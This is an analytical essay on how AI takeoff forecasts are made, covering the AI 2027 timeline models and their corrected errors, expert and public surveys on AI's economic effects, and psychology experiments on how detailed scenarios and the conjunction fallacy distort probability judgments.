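Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that more testing against data would be better, but replied that a model limited to well-measured factors would leave out some of the most important ones. They challenged others to produce a better forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought that much of the dispute was about how closely a model should match past data, and that titotal sometimes asked for too close a match. Even with a looser standard, the data weren't enough to decide between curves with such different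 futures, so the forecasters had to use their judgment.

Another objection turned out to point to a coding error. The forecasters had estimated that AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.1. When titotal ran their equation backwards, it implied that progress had sped up by about two-thirds since 2022, far more than the 3 to 30 percent that Jurkovic had estimated for AI's contribution. Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't address this in their reply.

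In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported a mistake in the same equation. They had meant to interpolate only the part of the speed-up above 1, but the code interpolated the whole factor. Halfway between 1.1 and 8.5, the code produced 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. This made the median date about nine months too early. The intended equation can't fall below 1, however far back it is run, so titotal's backward run had shown an effect of this error.

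Several other objections led to concessions.

| titotal's objection | Kokotajlo and Lifland's response |
|---|---|
| The "exponential" case also includes AI's help with research, so it grows faster than exponentially | They agreed to make this clear |
| The benchmark model's code ignores the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores and uses dates the forecasters chose | They defended adjusting the fit by judgment but agreed to explain it |
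| A graph they had shared publicly didn't come from the model | They agreed that it didn't represent typical runs and apologized |
| Shorter delays between training and release make recent progress look faster than it was | They stopped using the shorter delays as an argument for superexponential growth |

Kokotajlo and Lifland first replied that the critique wouldn't move their overall median significantly, but they later edited the reply to say that the resulting changes might. They still considered a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a serious possibility, and Lifland's updated models put the probability at about 25 to 40 percent.

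### Whether the models supported the date

titotal described *AI 2027* as a compelling story with seemingly rigorous research attached, and suspected that the combination had made it popular. Some readers outside AI research assumed that the models had generated the story. Oliver Habryka, whose organization built the website, said that the timelines forecast was mainly a check on whether the team's existing beliefs contradicted known trends. Kokotajlo found this partly right but thought it understated how much the forecasts had influenced the story.

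If the team had derived 2027 from the model, a serious flaw in the model would leave the date without support. But if the team only used the model to check a date that Kokotajlo already believed in, the flaw removes that check, and his argument about training AI for long tasks remains. Nobody could test that argument by examining the code, because it isn't in the code.

The timelines model was also a weak check on the 2027 date because it was unlikely to rule that date out. It had many adjustable inputs and a curve that could reach infinity within four years. In December 2025, the forecasters added notes to the timelines and takeoff forecasts saying that both rely substantially on intuitive judgment.

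AI 2027's title caused a related dispute because it uses the most likely year instead of the median. AI can arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier, and this long tail of late dates makes the median later without changing the most likely year.

The May 2025 update moved the median of the time-horizon model back by 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029, while its most likely year moved from 2026 to 2027. In the benchmark model, the median moved from December 2028 to March 2030, but 2027 remained about as likely as any other year. A story set in the most likely year can therefore keep its date even when the forecasters have become much less confident that its events will happen by then.

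Lifland told AXRP that the title had led people to focus on the exact year more than the team expected. He still thought many readers had moved in the right direction by taking seriously the possibility that AI could advance quickly. He may be right, but this judgment assumes that the forecasters' view was better than the one those readers held before.

### The missing diminishing returns

The original timelines models also contained an error that nobody on the team had noticed. When AI doubled the speed of software research, the models doubled the rate of software progress and kept it doubled for as long as AI provided the same help. This ignored diminishing returns, which set in sooner when research is faster. Lifland gave an extreme example on the podcast AXRP: an AI that could speed up today's research a millionfold would achieve very little if algorithms were already close to their limits.

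A less extreme example shows the size of the error. Suppose a company has accumulated 100 units of research and is adding 30 a year, and this annual effort grows at 30 percent a year. The stock then also grows at 30 percent a year. If AI suddenly doubles the annual effort, the stock starts growing at 60 percent a year. As the stock gets larger, the doubling matters less, and the growth rate falls to about 48 percent after one year, 41 percent after two and 34 percent after five. Software progress slows in the same proportion if each gain in efficiency needs a fixed percentage increase in the stock. The original models would have kept progress at the doubled rate.

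The team knew about diminishing returns. *AI 2027* explains in a box that a hundredfold speed-up in research would bring rapid gains for a few weeks or months before progress hit its limits. Kokotajlo and Lifland also allowed for diminishing returns in the takeoff forecast, by asking how long humans would need to do the same remaining work. An assumption in the timelines models therefore contradicted what members of the same team had written elsewhere on the website. Nobody had argued for this assumption, which came from a calculation that looked harmless.

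Peter Johnson, who was not on the team, pointed out problems with the timelines models, which led to a correction in May 2025, before titotal's critique. According to Lifland and Jurkovic's page, improving the treatment of diminishing returns delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon model and by 8 months in the benchmark model, more than any other change in that update.

The public code and documentation allowed outsiders to correct the model, which is an advantage of explicit models. But publishing them didn't catch the error before release. By the team's estimate, the timelines model had received about 5 percent as much effort as the story, and almost none of the reviewers of the later drafts looked at it. The team did ask FutureSearch's forecasters to review the model, but mainly wanted their estimates of the inputs and didn't specifically ask about the equations. Those estimates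 could be careful even if the equation combining them was wrong.

### Where the five-year delay came from

In December 2025, the group replaced the timelines and takeoff forecasts with the AI Futures Model. With Lifland's median inputs, the original time-horizon model had put a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if exponential. The new model put it in December 2031, almost five years after the superexponential date. The group attributed the delay to four changes.

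| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less acceleration from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a separate input | 1 year |

The two years for acceleration include the correction for diminishing returns and lower estimates of how much help earlier AI systems provide. The interpolation error explains about half of the reduction in those estimates. The model had also left out the computing power that experiments need, which implied that faster workers would never have to wait for chips.

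The group said that improvements to its modeling had changed its views more than new evidence had. In the table, it attributed about 0.6 years of the delay to new evidence that the 80 percent time horizon had grown more slowly than its median inputs predicted. Most of the rest came from reconsidering how AI progress works. A scenario team that waits for better data before revising its dates could therefore miss a larger source of error in its own equations.

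The forecasters' personal dates moved much less than the model's. In April 2025, Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder was already 2030, later than either model's, partly to allow for unknown mistakes. After the new model came out, Lifland's median for an automated coder, an easier milestone, was 2032. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to 2030. Lifland's allowance for mistakes offset some of the models' error before anyone identified it, but it wouldn't have helped readers who looked only at the models' results.

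Correcting the model didn't prove the story's date wrong. By November 2026, the group had moved its forecasts much earlier again after new evidence about the pace of AI research. Because a faulty calculation can produce a date that later looks reasonable, and a more careful one can produce a date that soon looks too late, readers need separate evidence to judge the method and the date.

### A second scenario from the same group

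Lifland described the group's next scenario to AXRP before it was released in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. *AI 2027* was meant as a prediction, but the new scenario would be at least partly a recommendation, with the US government acting as the group hopes it will. Lifland expected it to have far more supporting research than *AI 2027*, and said AGI in the scenario would probably arrive around 2030 by default.

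This time the group had a takeoff model before it published the story, and the default date matched Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time, which suggests that the model influenced the date at least indirectly. However, Kokotajlo's median also included judgments from outside the model, and Lifland didn't say which of the scenario's numbers came from model runs. The political events came from the writing process instead. Lifland said that writing a scenario forced the group to work out what rules an international agreement would need and how each party might respond.

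Comparing the two scenarios can't show whether it is better to write the story or build the model first. In a scenario that makes a recommendation, a government may do something unlikely because the writers want it to happen, so an event that departs from their forecasts isn't necessarily a mistake. The group had also learned from *AI 2027* and its critics before writing the second scenario, so any improvement could come from that experience, from the extra research or from having the model earlier.

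*AI 2027* shows that a team can publish its code, invite criticism and still overlook an assumption that shifts its model's forecast by a year. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether starting with the model would have prevented it, since the same people would have written the same equations. The number of known errors also doesn't show that the models were worse than the story, because an outsider could check the code against arithmetic and past data but had no comparable test for a mistaken belief about how Chinese leaders would respond to a stolen AI. A fairer comparison would give the same evidence to several separate teams and have some write the story first and others build the model first.

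## Surveys that ask experts for outcomes and surveys that ask for model inputs

A scenario team that lacks data can ask people for an outcome, such as economic growth in 2030, and let them decide how to estimate it. It can also ask about inputs, such as how much work AI will do, and combine the answers in a model. People asked for an outcome can use everything they know, including forces that no model contains, but their answers don't show how they weighed it. Asking for inputs shows more of the reasoning, but the result also depends on the modelers' equations. Of two large surveys about AI and the economy in 2026, one asked for outcomes and the other for inputs.

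### Growth forecasts from five groups

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. About 3 percent of the invited experts finished it. The team reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but this can't correct for any difference in views about AI between those who replied and those who didn't.

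Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, gave each a probability and forecast the economy under each.

| Scenario | Example from programming | Economists' average probability | Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | 47% | 2.6% a year |
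| Rapid | AI outperforms all freelance programmers | 14% | 3.3% a year |

The descriptions also cover research, creative work and robots. They describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people can, and respondents judge how soon anyone will use it.

The paper summarizes growth in the rapid scenario as "around 4%". The groups' medians for that scenario were between 3.3 and 3.7 percent a year for 2025–2029. For 2045–2049, they ranged from 3.5 percent among economists to 5.3 percent among the combined group of AI industry and policy experts. Without assuming any scenario, economists forecast 2.5 percent for both periods, just above the recent rate of 2.4 percent.

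The economists' answers for 2025–2029 are consistent with each other. Weighting their three scenario forecasts by the probabilities in the table gives growth of 2.5 percent. They expected AI to get much better but growth to be ordinary, because they thought even very capable AI would add little to growth.

### Comparing 4 percent with 15 percent

In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15.4 percent in a year. The two figures measure different things.

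| | Survey's rapid scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Period of growth | Yearly average for 2025–2029 or 2045–2049 | The twelve months to January 2030 |
| AI's abilities | Better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030 | Affects half of the economy's tasks, all of them cognitive, by January 2030 |
| Use of AI | Each respondent judges | 60 percent use on the affected tasks |
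| Meaning of the figure | Median forecast if the scenario happens | Result of assumed inputs, with no probability |

The period over which growth is averaged accounts for more than half of the gap. The extreme scenario leaves GDP 32.4 percent above a path that grows 2 percent a year. Over the five years from January 2025, GDP growth in that scenario averages just under 8 percent a year, compared with the economists' 3.3 percent.

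Timing may explain some of the rest. The AI in the survey's rapid scenario has to exist by the end of 2030, but the first growth period ends a year earlier, so respondents who imagined a late breakthrough had good reason to expect little growth before it. That reason doesn't apply to 2045–2049, for which economists still forecast only 3.5 percent growth. The Anthropic Institute's model stops in 2030, so it has no figure to compare with that forecast.

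The AI described in the survey is also more capable, since it includes robots, so weaker assumptions about AI can't explain the survey's lower forecast.

The economists still disagree with anyone who expects rapid AI progress to lead to Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Their median 90th-percentile growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 5.5 percent, so a typical economist gave growth of 8 percent a year less than a one-in-ten chance even if AI progress was rapid. This doesn't contradict Korinek and colleagues, who never claimed that the scenario was likely.

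The medians also don't reflect the minority who expect far more growth. The AI experts' median 90th-percentile forecast was 6.5 percent for 2025–2029. When Karger and colleagues instead pooled the experts' whole distributions, the 90th percentile reached 10 percent, where they capped growth in their analysis.

### Why the economists expected less growth

The economists' most common explanation was slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars. The Anthropic Institute's model contains few of these obstacles, so the economists may be accounting for real limits that the model leaves out.

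But the economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario was that generative AI would assist with 24 percent of work hours by 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. In the extreme scenario, AI is involved in 30 percent of tasks. These measures differ, because hours of assisted work exclude anything AI does alone, but they allow a rough calculation. The economists expected productivity in the rapid scenario to grow about one percentage point a year faster than it has recently, which adds up to about 5 percent of extra productivity over five years. Putting 24 percent and 5 percent into the Anthropic Institute's productivity formula gives a log gain per use of about 0.35, which is close to the modest scenario's 0.30 and far below the extreme scenario's 0.80. This suggests that the economists differed from the extreme scenario mainly in how much they expected each use of AI to raise productivity.

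Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. The survey displayed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have held the forecasts down. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), adds that some economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy had sustained it. Past growth is good evidence as long as its causes stay the same. But in semi-endogenous growth models, the number of human researchers limits growth, and AI researchers could remove that limit. All respondents saw the historical data, so the survey can't distinguish anchoring from a reasonable use of history. Showing the data to only a random half of them would have helped.

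The 15 percent growth in the extreme scenario comes mostly from three assumed inputs that rise together between mid-2026 and January 2030. The share of tasks AI affects goes from 14 to 50 percent, its use on those tasks from 10 to 60 percent, and the log gain per use from 0.45 to 0.80. Their product rises 38-fold, so an expert could find each change believable and still be surprised by their combined effect. Feedback loops can't explain the gap, because they add little to growth. AI's help with research raises the scenario's stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent.

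Research feedback could matter more by 2045–2049. Those with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to write about scientific breakthroughs, so some respondents considered this feedback. But the survey didn't ask respondents how strong they thought it would be.

### What the experts disagreed about

Karger and colleagues also split the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into its sources. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16 percent, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. This goes against the economist Tom Cunningham's conclusion that people disagree mainly about the AI and much less about the economics.

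The result depends on the economists expecting AI to have little effect on growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds 0.8 percentage points to growth, a difference of 13 points in its probability changes expected growth by 0.1 points. If it adds 12.5 points, as someone who expects 15 percent growth might think, the same difference changes expected growth by 1.7 points. The date of a takeoff could therefore be a much larger source of disagreement about growth among people who expect it to transform the economy.

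Beliefs about AI were also changing without much change in growth forecasts. A separate expert panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than this survey's respondents did, but made very similar economic forecasts. By March, the best AI could complete about half of software tasks that take people roughly 12 hours, which suggests that the programming part of the slow scenario was already nearly out of date.

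### Asking the public about inputs

Korinek and colleagues took the opposite approach in August 2026. They asked 10,980 US adults five questions through the polling company Morning Consult and converted the answers into inputs for their model. They didn't ask respondents to forecast GDP or unemployment.

| Question | Median answer | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| How many of eight listed tasks will AI do as well as a professional by 2030? | Six | Between substantial and extreme |
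| For what share of the tasks it can do will people use it? | 40% | Substantial |
| How much of that work will AI do alone? | 47% | Modest |
| How much time does AI save on a suitable task? | About a third | Substantial |
| How long will a displaced worker need to find a new occupation? | About eight months | Between substantial and extreme |

The model's median result was GDP 8.6 percent above its no-AI path in 2030, with 4.6 percent unemployment. In the substantial scenario, the figures are 8.3 and 4.6 percent.

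According to the paper's introduction, the team ran the model on the median answers. But for the results table, the team used a better method, running the model separately for each of the 3,259 respondents who answered all five questions about 2030 and then taking the median outcome. The two methods can give very different results, as an example with three invented respondents shows.

| | Share of tasks AI affects | Use on those tasks | Log gain per use | Productivity gain |
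|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2% |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Chloe | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.9% |
| Median of each input | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.8% |

The median respondent expects a gain of 1.2 percent, but the median inputs imply 3.8 percent, more than any of the three respondents expects. Each person gave at least one low answer that limits their result, and taking the median for each question separately removes all the low answers. The two methods would agree if the same person gave the median answer to every question.

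The real survey has a similar pattern. About 30 percent of respondents thought AI saved no time even on a task suited to it. The productivity formula therefore gives them a gain of zero, however capable or widely used they expect AI to become. Putting the public's median inputs into the formula gives a productivity gain of 4.6 percent, over 40 percent more than in the substantial scenario. A team that used only the medians would have reported that the public expected considerably more from AI.

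### Assumptions in the questions

Converting answers into inputs also adds judgments that respondents never made. The question about time saved refers to "today's AI", but the model uses the answer as the gain in 2030. This assumes that AI's benefit per use will stay flat for more than three years, whereas in the extreme scenario it nearly doubles. Korinek and colleagues also set every input they didn't ask about to its value in the substantial scenario, so the public's result was likely to resemble that scenario to some extent. Changing just one of these inputs, how easily the economy can add capital, can put the substantial scenario's GDP gain anywhere from 6.4 to 10 percent.

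The capability question had the largest effect. Based on the list of eight tasks, the median worker in a cognitive occupation expected AI to be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. Korinek and colleagues also asked workers what share of their own hours went to tasks that AI would be able to do about as well as they could, and the median answer in the same occupations was 27 percent. Using 27 percent instead would lower the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects from 0.44 to about 0.17, below even the modest scenario's 0.20.

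Both surveys included the US public, which also allows a rough comparison between outcome and input questions. In the earlier survey, which asked about growth directly, the public forecast 2.4 percent a year for 2025–2029, or 3.5 percent if AI progress was rapid. The public's answers about inputs in the later survey imply about 3.7 percent a year over the same period, more than the earlier group forecast even for rapid progress. The samples were different and AI improved between the surveys, so the type of question may not be the only cause of the gap. A fair test would put both sets of questions to the same people.

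### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Katja Grace and colleagues found an even larger wording effect when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. They also asked when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the 50 percent date was 2116.

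Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, so slow adoption doesn't explain the 69-year gap between the answers. Perhaps the word "occupation" made researchers think of particular jobs that seem hard to automate, while "task" made them think of small pieces of work. A scenario writer could cite the same survey to support human-level AI arriving within a generation or in the next century.

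The choice of respondents matters too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which half expected AI that works more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90 percent by 2040. Epoch AI roughly characterizes them as junior AI professionals with views fairly common in the AI safety community. Their earlier dates don't show that the researchers surveyed in 2023 have changed their minds, because the two groups are made up of different people.

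### Judgment in takeoff models

Takeoff modelers also need inputs that nobody has measured, and they often estimate these themselves or ask only a few colleagues. The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* used small surveys to check one speed-up, but it relied on the forecasters' own guesses for how long humans would take to do the research without AI.

People can make very different guesses from the same evidence, as they did for research taste. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the three forecasters at the AI Futures Project had early results from the same test of AI's research taste. Lifland put the rate of improvement at 2.3, Kokotajlo kept 3, and Halstead, who was choosing values for the first time, chose 2.69. With the model's other inputs as they were in December 2025, the ten doublings in the earlier example take about 7 years with Halstead's values, 14 with Lifland's and 6 with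 Kokotajlo's.

The same forecasters' simple model of coding uplift also depends on a survey. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast at first and 4 times as fast seven months later. The excess over 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Mythos Preview, the latest model at the time, was above Anthropic's long-term trend, so the forecasters treated it as if it had come out later, when the trend would have reached its level. This stretches the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months.

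With Kokotajlo's median inputs, an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an automated coder, the excess has to double about 4.25 times.

| Doubling time | Basis | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Staff surveys at face value | 8.5 months | Spring 2027 |
| 3.5 months | Staff surveys, corrected for the trend | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 5 months | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | May 2028 |

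The forecasters think Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant exaggeration wouldn't change the doubling time. If staff always reported twice the true excess, the true excess would still have grown twelvefold. But if their exaggeration doubled between the surveys, one of the 3.6 doublings wouldn't be real, and the corrected doubling time would be almost five months. Kokotajlo had other reasons for choosing five months, but a moderate change in staff enthusiasm would be enough to justify the same number.

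Kokotajlo also relied on the surveys more for the growth of uplift than for its current level. Staff reported an uplift of 4, but he estimated 2, partly because METR had measured only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downward. Starting from 4 would shorten the 21-month wait to 13 months.

The forecasters mostly tried to set inputs without looking at the results, which makes it harder to adjust an input until the date looks right. This safeguard is limited for people who have published dates for years and know which way each input moves the date.

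### Why agreement between methods can mislead

The AI Futures Project uses three methods to estimate how capable an AI must be to count as an automated coder. One extends the time-horizon trend to the task length such a coder would need. Another uses coding uplift and its growth rate. The newest extends the relationship between AI capability and the leading AI company's revenue to the revenue the forecasters would expect that company to have when coding is automated. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three gave similar dates. He was "struck" by the agreement and became slightly more confident in his forecast.

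The agreement between the uplift and revenue methods is some evidence for their results. If the uplift method had pointed to 2027 and the revenue method to 2045, at least one of them would have had a serious problem. The forecasters also don't seem to have chosen the methods to get a particular result, because a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already suggested uplift and revenue as alternatives to the time-horizon trend.

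But all three methods feed into the same model. Each helps set the capability an automated coder needs, and the model then uses the same assumptions about chips, staff and software progress to estimate when AI will reach it. If the assumed software progress is too slow, all three dates will be too late.

The same person also chose the inputs for all three. There is no data on what time horizon or revenue an automated coder would bring, so someone who expects one in 2028 may find values that lead to 2028 more natural, even without doing the calculation. The revenue method also requires a judgment about growth. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used median rates of fivefold to sevenfold a year. Another tenfold rise would take 12 months at the old rate, 14 months at sevenfold and 17 at fivefold.

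Shared errors greatly reduce the value of additional forecasts. If three forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging them reduces the typical error by 42 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 7 percent. Nobody has measured the correlation between the errors of these three methods, but the methods have enough in common that it could be high.

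The forecasts varied more between forecasters than Kokotajlo's did between methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives each forecaster's final forecast, which includes adjustments made outside the model. The median dates for an automated coder are November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance of one by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90 percent until October 2070.

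## Experiments on how detailed stories and formulas affect judgment

A forecaster who has just read a vivid story may give its ending a higher probability than one who saw only the question. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly with events such as elections, floods and diplomatic crises. Other psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. These experiments show which errors readers and writers of AI takeoff scenarios are likely to make, although they didn't use such scenarios.

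### Why extra details can make a story more convincing

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Every future that contains both A and B also contains A, so

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

People often break this conjunction rule when B seems to explain A. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this tendency on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The forecasters rated the combination more than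 three times as likely as the suspension alone, even though it could not be more likely.

People are more likely to judge two events together as more probable than one of them alone when the events seem linked. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, because every man it describes has also had a heart attack, but 58 percent chose it. When the question was whether a second, unrelated man was over 55, only 29 percent made the mistake.

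Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent of students ranked it above drug addiction. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50 percent did, even though this version excludes killings for any other reason.

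A writer turns a growth model into a story by adding causes and motives. A reader may therefore think the theft of an AI model is more likely once the story explains why Chinese leaders want it. In the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the same warning to futurists and asks readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to each prediction.

The Istanbul result has a more charitable explanation. Reading about Poland may have alerted some forecasters to a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked. In that case, the others' estimate was too low, and the scenario improved the judgment of those who read it. The two averages are still inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which was closer to the truth.

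This explanation doesn't cover people who saw both questions and still rated the combination as more likely. In another version of the heart-attack problem, students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one, and 65 percent gave the second group the higher figure. When Tversky and Kahneman asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, the share fell to 25 percent. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that counts make many such biases disappear, a claim Collins reviews in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In this case counts reduced the error but didn't remove it. Scenario teams could likewise ask experts in how many of 100 futures an AI automates coding, and in how many of those a rival steals the AI.

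### A chain of six likely steps

Suppose an expert thinks each step of a takeoff story has an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance that the story is still on track |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding at a leading company | 80% | 80% |
| AI matches the best researchers' taste | 80% | 64% |
| The company has enough chips for experiments | 80% | 51% |
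| Progress accelerates | 80% | 41% |
| A rival country steals the AI | 80% | 33% |
| Both governments let development continue | 80% | 26% |

If each of a story's six steps has an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, even though every step seems likely. At 90 percent per step, the result is 53 percent, and at 70 percent it is 12 percent. Being ten points too confident about each step can therefore more than double the story's estimated probability.

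Each step's probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps. A company that has automated coding probably has a lot of chips, so an expert who estimates the third step without assuming the first two may give too low a number. Multiplying such numbers would make the story look less likely than the expert believes.

The 26 percent is also the probability of this particular path, and takeoff could happen without a theft. If the path includes a takeoff, 26 percent is the minimum probability of takeoff, so a critic who multiplies the steps and concludes that takeoff has a 26 percent chance is mistaken too.

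Tversky and Kahneman add that scenarios make a plan look more likely to succeed than to fail. Success follows one sequence of likely steps, which is easy to imagine, while failure can happen in many ways, each unlikely, and few people list them all. In the example, there is a 74 percent chance that something departs from the story, but no single departure would make as good a story.

### Imagining and listing outcomes

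Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better season record.

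Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined result, but this made no further difference, which suggests that a story can influence readers even if it gives no reasons for its ending. A book chapter co-written by Reynolds lists several later studies with results similar to Carroll's. In one, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think that event was more likely to happen to them. In the chapter's own experiment, however, imagining hard-to-picture symptoms of an invented disease made the disease seem *less* likely. For the same reason, readers may underestimate the likelihood of a takeoff that consists mostly of invisible changes inside a data center.

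Listing the ways something could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, also changes its apparent probability. In Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis *H* against an alternative *A* is

$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}$$

where *s* is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each. Splitting *H* into cases brings more evidence to mind, so *s(H)* goes up and the judged probability rises. Splitting *A* lowers it. When Tversky and Koehler asked students about causes of death, the average estimate for natural causes was 58 percent. The estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 percent.

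To rule out the possibility that the students took the list as a hint about what was important, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was random, so it could not serve as a hint, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical cases had no effect and listing unusual ones lowered estimates. Karmarkar (2022) found that giving the low probability of each route could also make the total seem smaller. Someone who reads about four routes to takeoff, each labeled "5 percent", may remember four unlikely events and forget that they add up to 20 percent.

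Splitting takeoff into alternative routes and adding their probabilities therefore tends to raise the estimate, while splitting it into required steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to lower it, especially if the organizer leaves out other routes. An organizer can check for this effect by using both methods with the same experts and looking for a large gap between the results.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

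In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described an exercise in which political experts worked through scenarios about the breakup of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. Bryan Caplan summarized the results for Econlib (2006). The experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, but afterwards those for Canada's possible futures added up to 158 percent on average. The experts had raised their estimates for events that didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

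The scenarios had the largest effect on specialists in the subject whom Tetlock called foxes, meaning open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas. Foxes otherwise forecast better than hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, but here the hedgehogs dismissed the stranger scenarios and stayed closer to the truth. Scenario organizers often look for subject experts who are willing to consider unusual futures, and the exercise may distort these experts' probabilities the most.

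The drop in accuracy is harder to apply to AI than the excess probability. Canada stayed together, so anything that made experts take a breakup more seriously was bound to make their forecasts worse. The same exercise might have improved their forecasts if the outcome had been dramatic. The excess probability is an error whatever happens, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot total more than 100 percent, and the experts' totaled 158 percent.

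An organizer who collects a probability for each scenario can see when the total exceeds 100 percent and rescale the numbers. A 40 percent estimate in a set that adds up to 158 percent becomes 25 percent. Rescaling corrects the total but may not recover the experts' original views, because the estimates for more vivid scenarios may have been inflated more than the others. Scenario sets without probabilities, such as CFG's ten endings, have no total to check, but readers may still believe too strongly in all ten.

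### The reply that a scenario is one sample

A scenario writer can accept the conjunction rule and still defend detailed stories, because the actual future will also contain thousands of details that nobody would have thought likely together. Any exact sequence of ten coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024, but someone who has never seen a coin tossed can learn from one sequence that runs of three heads or tails are common. Similarly, a takeoff story can show how a theft might affect a safety decision, even if the theft never happens.

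Writing out the details can also reveal a gap that a vague forecast would hide. Someone who expects AI to take power gradually and peacefully may find, when writing the story, that one of the steps makes no sense. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

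The reply works best for a sample drawn at random. A writer chooses each event, usually because it seems plausible or interesting, so the story can leave out the kinds of surprises that real futures contain. Writers could include some of these surprises by assigning a probability to each uncertain event and rolling dice to decide what happens. They could repeat this several times and publish all the stories, since even a well-chosen path doesn't show how widely the others differ.

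### Whether several scenarios reduce overconfidence

Scenario consultants have long argued that considering several futures makes people less sure of any one of them. Schoemaker (1993) found some support for this in experiments with MBA students. After using scenarios, the students widened the ranges around their forecasts of figures such as profit margins and market shares. Schoemaker suggested that the conjunction fallacy makes each story seem too likely, which offsets people's overconfidence in their original expectation.

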